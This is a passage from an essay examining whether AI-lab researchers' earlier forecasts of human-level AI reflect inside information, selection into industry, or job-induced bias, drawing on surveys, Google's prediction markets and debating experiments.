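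This is the strongest evidence that insiders know something relevant that the public does not. METR had no reason to exaggerate how much it could not publish, and it described the missing material in general terms. But it added that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Access to secret data evidently does not settle the question, even for people who study it full time. Such access may justify a somewhat different forecast from an outsider's, but it hardly justifies much more confidence.

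### How long the advantage lasts

Anthropic published its March poll within about three months, and newer evidence came out faster. The August figure for AI-led work appeared on 18 September, and METR's October assessment appeared on 5 November. These short delays apply only to evidence the company chose to release.

Even a short delay in getting data matters when things change this quickly. If the share of work that Claude led rose from 1% in February to 26% in August, and the odds (the share it led divided by the share it didn't) grew at a constant rate, the share in June was about 10%. In August, an outsider with two-month-old data would have thought that Claude led a tenth of the work when it led about a quarter. But someone who had the June figure and knew the trend could have predicted the August one.

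Once a company releases a model, professors can test it themselves, and most of the advantage from having used that model early disappears. The company still knows how much computing power the training took, which methods failed and how its next model is doing. The advantage therefore keeps renewing itself as long as a stronger model is always in development. It will grow if companies stop releasing their best models for research, which many of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half thought that labs would keep such models to themselves, a fifth thought they would release them, and the rest thought it depended on things such as company culture. (The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for those who expected more such models to be reserved for internal use.)

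Twelve participants said labs might keep AI systems for internal use to preserve an advantage over competitors, and ten mentioned scarce computing power. One former lab researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries, in which case selling it to customers would be a waste. But ten participants pointed out that the labs need revenue and investors. Three doubted that a lab could keep its lead secret for long, since employees change jobs and other teams make the same discoveries.

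Lab and university researchers also still work together on this subject. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors including OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, and professors from Toronto, Montréal, Berkeley and Oxford. Another co-author, the economist Anton Korinek, lists both the University of Virginia and Anthropic as employers. Lab staff presumably don't share confidential results with their co-authors, but a professor who writes a paper with them will get some idea of how worried they are.

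### How old forecasts turned out

If company researchers have inside knowledge, their forecasts should eventually prove more accurate. The 2016 survey now allows a fair test, because respondents gave dates for 32 narrow milestones and expected 20 of them within ten years. Grace and colleagues noted at the time that these would provide "ground-truth evidence about the reliability of individual experts".

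The aggregate forecast missed most badly on mathematics. Under that forecast, AI would equal the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for undergraduates, in 33.8 years (2050) and prove publishable theorems in 43.4 years (late 2059). In July 2025, a Google system scored 35 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students. This met the gold-medal standard but did not quite prove that AI could equal the best human contestants. By late 2026, AI systems were settling open research problems, and there was no serious doubt that AI could match the best undergraduates.

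The theorem milestone requires a machine to prove theorems fit for top journals "routinely and autonomously", and to come up with the theorems as well. People had posed most of the problems that AI systems had settled by then, so the milestone is arguably still partly open. Even so, the main ability it describes arrived more than 30 years before the forecast date.

By 2023, researchers' estimates had become somewhat earlier. Respondents to that year's survey by Grace and colleagues gave all but six of 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. The six exceptions included proving publishable theorems and solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward. Three years after the survey, the estimate for theorems, at least, already looked too late.

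Other milestones came on time, late or not at all:

| 2016 milestone | 50% date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | Early 2020 | About on time; Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | Start of 2022 | Date passed with no robot publicly known to do it |
| Assemble any LEGO set with ordinary robot hardware | Late 2024 | Date passed with no robot publicly known to do it |
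| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | Early 2026 | Early; chatbots could do it by about 2023 |
| Beat the fastest humans over 5 km in a city, on two legs | Early 2028 | Date not yet reached |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | Early 2050 | More than 20 years early |
| Prove publishable theorems | Late 2059 | More than 30 years early, at least in part |

The 2016 respondents thus gave dates that were too late for mathematics and writing and too early for robots' manual dexterity. When Grace and colleagues compared 18 of the tasks across surveys, the newer dates were later for 15. Some of this shift was unavoidable, because nobody in 2023 could name a date before 2023, even for a task they had expected AI to do by then.

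### Why "sooner" has looked right

When AI reaches a milestone early, everyone who predicted an earlier date looks good, whatever their reasons. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on other kinds of prediction) when AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. According to Gizmodo, the experts said 2030, the superforecasters said 2035, and it happened in 2025. The experts came closer, perhaps because they knew more about AI. But someone who had just subtracted five years from every superforecaster's date would have done equally well on this question.

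80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* adds that the 2022 superforecasters lacked expertise in AI and had already been wrong about how fast training compute would grow. This suggests that knowledge of the field matters, but not whether company researchers know more than academics, since companies and universities both employ AI experts.

A scoring rule can help separate knowledge from a general habit of naming early dates. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a person gave an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The table applies it to three invented forecasters. The cautious one resembles the 2016 aggregate forecast, which put the chance of AI folding laundry by the start of 2022 at 50%. The aggregate probability for the Putnam math competition would have been roughly 15% by 2026 if its forecast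 curve had the same shape as the one for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

| Invented forecaster | Putnam by 2026 (happened) | Laundry by 2022 (did not) | Score on Putnam | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 15% | 50% | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Early about everything | 30% | 70% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Knows which task is easier | 30% | 30% | 0.49 | 0.29 |

A forecaster who predicts early dates for every task does as well on the Putnam math competition alone as one who understands the tasks, but the advantage of predicting early disappears entirely when laundry is included.

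Public statements are a poor substitute for such scores. The anonymous website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) had settled five well-known predictions by August 2026 and judged only one correct, the gold medal in mathematics. The four misses were Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. These misses make the company leaders look bad, just as the mathematics results make people with early dates look good. But the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, and forecasts of early dates can fail first, while nobody can yet mark a professor wrong for saying that human-level AI won't arrive before 2060.

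Hinton's forecast is hard to credit to either sector, because he was working for both Google and the University of Toronto when he made it in 2016. Amodei's forecast was nearly right about his own company, though a little late, and wrong about the rest of the world. By mid-2026, Anthropic's leadership estimated that Claude was writing at least 90% of the company's code, counting scripts and experiments. Inside knowledge seems to have helped Amodei predict what AI could do, but not how slowly other companies would adopt it. HLMI forecasts are about feasibility, so they should suffer less from this kind of error.

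Nobody appears to have published accuracy scores for industry and academic researchers on the same questions. Todd found that company leaders came closer than other groups, but that finding covers a few prominent people in a period when early dates did well. The 2016 survey has better data. It collected about 1,200 forecasts on 32 milestones, with between 24 and 52 for each, and the team looked up where respondents worked. If industry's share was the same as in the full sample, about 250 of those forecasts came from company researchers. Only about nine of these would be about the Putnam and six or seven about the theorems, far too few to compare the sectors on either question alone. But combining the 20 milestones that respondents expected by 2026 would give a reasonable first estimate of which sector forecast better, if the team still has the employer labels and can match them to the answers.

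## Whether selection into industry explains the gap

Suppose a survey finds that academics put HLMI 25 years away and company researchers put it at 20. The five-year gap could come from what people learn and feel at a company, or from the kind of person who takes a job there. To tell which, we would need to know how the company researchers would have answered if they had worked at universities, and nobody can observe that directly.

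Let A be the academics' average wait, I the company researchers' average wait, and I* the average that the same company researchers would give if they all worked in universities. Then

A − I = (I* − I) + (A − I*).

The first bracket is the employment effect on people in industry, the number of years by which their jobs have brought their dates forward. The second is selection, the gap that would remain if everyone worked in academia. The equation holds for any value of I*, so the same five-year gap fits very different explanations:

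| Explanation | I* | Employment effect | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All selection | 20 years | 0 | 5 |
| All employment effect | 25 years | 5 | 0 |
| A mixture | 23 years | 3 | 2 |
| Opposite effects | 15 years | −5 | 10 |

In the last row, strong optimists join companies and the work then makes them more cautious. The two effects could cancel completely, so selection could be strong even if a survey found no gap.

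The equation uses academia as the baseline, but academia isn't necessarily neutral. If university life leads people to give later dates, the employment effect includes that influence. It also combines all the ways a job can affect someone's estimate, including inside information, shares and colleagues' opinions. A large employment effect would therefore be consistent with both the information view and the view that incentives bias people.

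### Differences in background

Part of the selection term may arise because the sectors differ in traits that go with early or late dates, rather than because people choose jobs based on their views on AI. This composition effect is easy to estimate by multiplying the difference between the sectors in how common a trait is by the difference in forecasts that goes with it.

Region of education is the best-measured case. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. If their share were ten percentage points higher in industry than in academia, that alone would create a gap of about one year (0.10 × 11). To create the example's full five-year gap, their share would have to be about 45 points higher. Almost two-fifths of the forecasters had studied in Asia, so if 18% of forecasters worked in industry, about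 three-quarters of the industry researchers and less than a third of the academics would have to be Asia-educated, which seems very unlikely.

The best source on researchers' age and gender in each sector is *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which matched the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to Census Bureau employment records covering 2001 to 2021. By about 2020, the median age was 37 in industry and 42 in academia, and women made up 23% of researchers in industry and 29% in academia. The 2019 regression by Zhang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how age and gender relate to timelines, but neither association was statistically significant, so the last two columns of the table are best guesses with wide margins of error.

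| Trait | Difference between the sectors | Forecasts of people with the trait | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in Asia | Ten points more common in industry (assumed) | 11 years sooner | Industry about a year earlier |
| Age | Industry five years younger | Older people slightly sooner | Industry about a year later |
| Gender | Women six points less common in industry | Women's wait about 31% shorter | Industry about half a year later |

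The age row relies on two more assumptions. The published coefficient is −0.070, and its standard error is so large that the team probably measured age in standard deviations rather than years. If one standard deviation is about eight years, a group five years younger would predict a wait about 4% longer. The effect could easily have the opposite sign in the surveys, though, because a third of the 2019 respondents were students, so the academics may be younger than the company researchers.

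Subfield could matter more than any of these, but none of the surveys reports HLMI dates by both subfield and sector. If the share of researchers working specifically on AGI were five percentage points higher in industry than in academia, and they gave dates 20 years earlier than other researchers, as AI Impacts once found in public predictions, that would explain another year of the gap.

In Zhang's regression, academics' predicted wait for human-level AI went from 9% longer than industry's to 19% longer once the team controlled for traits such as region, age and gender. The gap should have shrunk if differences in background explained it, so the result does not support that explanation.

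Adjusting for a person's first degree is safe because the degree comes before the job. Subfield and citations, however, can change because of the job. Someone who joins a frontier lab may switch to language models and stop publishing, and adjusting for either trait would then remove part of the employment effect along with the composition effect. Zhang's models adjust for citations, but this probably made little difference because citations were nearly unrelated to predicted dates in that sample.

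### Who moves to industry

The larger question is whether people who expect human-level AI early are more likely to choose industry than similar people who expect it late. Akcigit and colleagues have the best data on who moves into industry. They counted anyone whose main job was outside a college, university or business school as working in industry, so this group includes people at hospitals and other employers that few people would call AI companies.

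By this definition, 68% of American AI researchers worked in industry by 2019, up from 48% in 2001. The share of academics leaving for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s, and among those under 40 it rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. After 2017, when Google researchers published the design behind today's language models, all the growth in moves by young academics was to large, old firms (those with at least 1,000 employees and 20 years in business). About 70% of those who left academia were still in industry five years later.

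As more researchers move to industry, academics become the less typical group. If two-thirds of researchers work in industry and selection creates a five-year gap between the two groups' estimates, the industry average would be only 1.6 years earlier than the average for all researchers, and the academic average would be 3.4 years later.

Surveys of conference authors reach more academics than industry researchers, because people in industry publish less. In 2019, industry accounted for 68% of AI researchers but only 32% of AI papers. Researchers who moved from a university to industry published about 65% fewer papers a year than similar researchers who moved between universities. If the people most convinced that AGI is near tend to join projects that publish nothing, the surveys miss them and understate selection into industry.

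#### Money

Higher pay gives people a strong reason to move to industry, whatever they think about AGI. In 2015 dollars, the threshold for the top 1% of earnings rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021 in industry, and from $301,000 to $392,000 in academia. Moving to industry raised an AI researcher's earnings by 63% compared with moving to another university, while the increase for scientists in general was 23%.

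High salaries probably weaken sorting by belief, because 63% more pay can also attract a professor who thinks HLMI is a century away. But people who expect AI to transform the economy soon should value shares in an AI company more than sceptics do. The earnings data include shares and options once employees receive them or cash them in, but leave out unexercised options and later gains, so they miss some of the pay that should appeal most to those people.

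Some academics take industry money without leaving their universities. Akcigit and colleagues found that a growing share of AI academics' income came from second jobs. Fortune (2025) later reported that professors disagreed about whether joint posts at companies and universities were declining. Some saw no change, but one at New York University said they had declined because companies now offer millions for full-time work. If that is right, people who once worked in both sectors increasingly have to choose one, and selection could explain more of the gap.

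#### A taste for science

Economists have long suspected that scientists choose jobs according to what they enjoy. Scott Stern made the idea influential in 2004 by comparing job offers to biologists. Employers that gave scientists more freedom to take part in open science tended to pay less, as if scientists were accepting lower salaries in exchange for that freedom. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, surveyed more than 400 science and engineering PhD students about their desire for independence, publication and peer recognition and their interest in basic research. Students who preferred industry had a weaker taste for science in this sense and cared more about salary and access to resources.

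Akcigit and colleagues recorded papers, patents and earnings, and the studies of taste recorded preferences, but none of this work measures beliefs about AI. It shows that the sectors attract different people, but a difference in taste produces a difference in timelines only if taste and timelines are correlated. If company researchers score half a standard deviation lower on taste for science, and the correlation between this taste and the logarithm of the HLMI wait is 0.2, then with the spread of 1.2 log units found in the surveys, academics' waits would be longer by 0.5 × 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.12 log units, or about 13%. That is similar to the 2019 estimates, but the 0.2 is invented. With a correlation of zero there would be no gap, and if people who love basic research tended to expect it to succeed sooner, academics would give earlier dates than company researchers.

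### Whether a job changes what people believe

#### Betting inside Google

From April 2005, Google let employees bet on the company's future, which produced unusually good data on how staff think about their employer's projects. They traded securities that paid out if a stated event happened, such as a product launching on time. If a security that pays 1 trades at 0.46, the traders together give the event a chance of roughly 46%. Employees traded with play money, which bought raffle tickets for prizes worth a total of $10,000 a quarter.

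Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, analysed the bets of 1,463 Google employees up to September 2007. Outcomes that were good for Google were overpriced by about 10 percentage points. The bias was much larger in two-outcome markets, where the better outcome traded at 46% on average but came true only about 20% of the time, counting each trade equally. The bias was also about 4 points larger on the day after Google's share price rose 2%, but this increase disappeared a day later. Mood seems a better explanation than genuine good news about the company, which would have had a more lasting effect.

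*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), a later analysis, compared Google with two other companies and looked more closely at who was optimistic. Google's bias came from markets on whether projects would finish on time, the kind of outcome employees control. People who worked on a project, and their friends, were more likely to bet optimistically on it. There was no such optimism about outside events. At Koch Industries, where a selected group of staff bet only on outside events such as commodity prices and elections, the study found almost no bias of any kind.

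If the Google pattern carries over to AI timelines, optimistic bias about when HLMI will arrive should be concentrated in the labs trying to build it. Researchers at those labs have colleagues working on HLMI, while someone who builds recommendation systems elsewhere follows it more as outside news.

The results for new employees fit less well. New hires at Google were more optimistic than longer-serving employees, as one would expect if optimists join and then become more realistic with experience. This is the pattern in the "opposite effects" row of the table above. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz point out that most of the new hires had come straight from university and may not have realised that Google's deadlines were aspirational. Google itself advised setting targets that it would meet about 65% of the time.

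The optimism at Google had almost disappeared by the end of the period, as traders gained experience and the unsuccessful ones dropped out. Traders saw the results of their bets every quarter, but people who forecast HLMI may wait decades for a result, so they would get no comparable correction, although their forecasts of the next model's abilities can be checked within months. Everyone in these markets also worked for Google, so the data show that employees are biased about their own projects but not how much more optimistic they are than academics would have been.

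A bias in probability can be roughly converted into years. The invented respondent's curve for HLMI reaches 50% after 20 years and 60% after 25. If optimism had raised her probabilities by 10 points around the 50% mark, her unbiased curve would reach 50% after 25 years instead of 20. That five-year shift happens to equal the gap in the example, but nobody knows whether a bias about quarterly deadlines has the same size for an event decades away.

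#### Moving desks

The earlier Google study also tested whether colleagues influence each other, and its method is more useful here than its exact result. People who sat close together placed similar bets, which could be because they influenced each other or because Google had seated like-minded people together. The gap between industry and academic researchers raises the same problem, since working in industry could change researchers' estimates, or researchers who already held different estimates could be more likely to go into industry.

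Google's American employees moved desks about every 90 days, so Cowgill and colleagues could compare each person's bets with those of their present, past and future neighbours. The bets resembled those of present neighbours and of people who had sat nearby three months earlier, but had little in common with those of people who would sit nearby three months later. If Google had been seating like-minded people together, future neighbours' bets should have been similar too. The influence was also very local, since people on different floors of a building agreed no more than people in different cities.

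This makes it plausible that a researcher's timeline changes after they join a lab where everybody talks about AGI. It doesn't show that the change would be a mistake, because neighbours pass on good information as well as moods. Most of the bets were also on subjects outside people's main work. A researcher who has spent years thinking about AI progress may have a firmer opinion about HLMI than a programmer had about how many users Gmail would gain.

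#### Debaters with random sides

Employees choose their employers, so even the Google data can't fully show how gaining a reason to believe something affects a person. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) studied competitive debating, where people gain such a reason by chance. Organisers randomly assign each team to argue for or against a motion, such as one regretting the EU's freedom of movement. The teams get 15 minutes to prepare and may not look anything up.

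The researchers surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four tournaments between 2019 and 2021. Just before each debate, the debaters estimated how likely it was that a relevant factual statement was true, and that their side of the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms. They could win money for accurate answers. They also divided a donation between charities.

After fifteen minutes of preparation, debaters who had to argue for a motion gave facts that suited it a probability 7.2 percentage points higher than debaters who had to argue against it. Their estimates of the chance of winning in other rooms differed by 5.9 points. Both differences are about a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly a fifth of the average effect in laboratory studies. The two sides' answers to the charity question did not clearly differ before the debate.

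Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour hardly changed this. The difference over facts narrowed to about 5 points, and the difference in confidence widened to about 8. At the two online tournaments, the researchers raised the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 for some teams, but this had no detectable effect on factual beliefs. More experienced debaters were less biased about facts but just as biased about which side would win. The adjudicators, who had no side, gave factual probabilities between those of the two groups. By analogy, professors who argue in grant applications that current methods will fail may move as far from a neutral view as company researchers do.

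The debaters were assigned their sides at random, so selection cannot explain these results. They are the strongest evidence in this section that a role can change beliefs. But a debater's whole task is to argue, and most company researchers never have to defend a date for AGI to an audience. The finding applies best to chief executives, recruiters and people who raise money, who do this all the time. Researchers also have years rather than a debater's 15 minutes, which gives them time to check their beliefs against their own experiments but also to talk themselves into those beliefs.

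If the effect did carry over at full strength, it would make the academics' wait about 35% longer than the industry wait, because a quarter of a standard deviation is about 0.3 log units when the survey spread is 1.2 log units. That is more than either 2019 estimate but well within their margins of error. An effect half as strong would make the wait about 16% longer, close to the larger estimate. The surveys so far are therefore consistent with motivated belief explaining all of the gap or none of it.

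### People who leave the labs

Some people have left frontier labs and continued to expect AGI within a few years. This looks like evidence against incentives as the explanation for their short timelines, since they no longer have an employer to please. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, is perhaps the clearest example. He resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him his shares. He then helped write a widely read scenario in which AI surpasses people within a few years.

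His case is better documented than most because he had also published a detailed scenario of rapid progress, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, before he joined OpenAI. He evidently took fast progress seriously without having a job at a lab or shares in one. This is consistent with selection into industry, though the job may still have made his estimates earlier or later. Aschenbrenner's case lacks an earlier forecast of this kind.

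Such cases are weak evidence even when the facts are clear. A person who leaves industry and still expects human-level AI soon may have held that view before joining, may still be relying on what they learned there, or may be reluctant to give up a belief they have defended in public. Former employees may also still have an incentive to hold this view, because they may keep shares or build a new career on their warnings.

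The people who write publicly about leaving a lab are also an unusual group. Someone who leaves because the speed of progress frightens them has a reason to write about it, while someone who leaves because AGI now seems distant and the work dull will probably start another job without writing about it. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, the four former lab researchers had more mixed views than the seven current ones. Perhaps they became less confident after leaving, or perhaps doubters are more likely to leave.

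Even a change in one researcher's estimate is hard to interpret, because estimates have shifted across the field. The survey estimate for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. If a researcher left a lab in 2022 and in 2023 gave a date ten years earlier than before, the employer might seem to have kept the researcher from giving the earlier date, but the researcher's estimate would have moved less than the field's.

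### Asking the same people before and after

To separate selection from the employment effect, researchers would have to record people's timelines before and after they change sector, and ask people who stay put the same questions at the same times. Suppose a team asks a group of academics in 2026 and again in 2029, by which time some have moved to companies:

| Group | 50% year named in 2026 | 50% year named in 2029 | Change |
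|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to a company | 2045 | 2038 | 7 years earlier |
| Stayed in academia | 2050 | 2046 | 4 years earlier |

Between 2026 and 2029, researchers who stayed in universities shifted their estimates four years earlier, which is the effect of news about AI on both groups. Those who left for industry shifted theirs by three years more, and this extra shift is the estimated effect of employment. Their estimates were already five years earlier in 2026, when everyone still worked in universities, and that difference is due to selection. Selection and employment together make up the eight-year gap in 2029.

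The calculation assumes that without the move, the movers' dates would have changed by as much as the stayers' did. This could fail if, for example, a professor tries a new model in March, becomes convinced that AGI is near and joins a lab in September because of that belief. If the surveys were taken that January and the following January, the calculation would count the change in belief as an effect of the job.

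Akcigit and colleagues' study of earnings and publications is a good template for testing selection. They followed people for three years before each move, as well as three years after, to see whether the groups had already begun to diverge. They also compared people who went to industry with people of the same age, in the same field and year, who moved to another university, since people who change jobs may differ from those who don't. Applied to timelines, the method would need at least two or three surveys before anyone moves. It could also use the test from Google's desks. If academics' dates already resemble those of the company they will later join, that is selection, and if the resemblance appears only after they arrive, it is an employment effect.

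Such a study should begin early in people's careers. Lab Manager's *One-Third of PhDs Lose Interest in Academic Careers* describes a survey in which Roach and Sauermann questioned 854 doctoral students at 39 American universities at the start of their studies and again three years later. At the start, 80% were interested in an academic career, but a third of those students had lost interest entirely by the second survey. A team that first asked about timelines during the job search would miss any changes during those three years.

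The number of people needed depends on how stable individual forecasts are. Suppose that the employment effect is the full five years in the first example, 20 years instead of 25, and that the team wants a four-in-five chance of detecting it. The team needs about 100 people who move to industry if the correlation between people's log waits in forecasts made three years apart is 0.8, and about 250 if it is only 0.5. At the recent rate of 3.4% a year, about a tenth of academics would move within three years, so the team would have to follow between 1,000 and 2,500 academics. Recruiting only people under 40, who move about twice as often, would reduce this to between 600 and 1,500.

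Those numbers are achievable, since the 2023 survey collected 1,714 HLMI forecasts in a single wave. Keeping people in the study would be harder. Only 24% of the 2016 respondents replied when Zhang and colleagues wrote to them again, and at that rate the study would have to start with about 4,000 to 10,000 academics of all ages. Company researchers are also less likely than academics to answer surveys, so the movers would be the most likely to drop out. If those who went to frontier labs stopped replying, the study would measure only what happens to people who join other companies.
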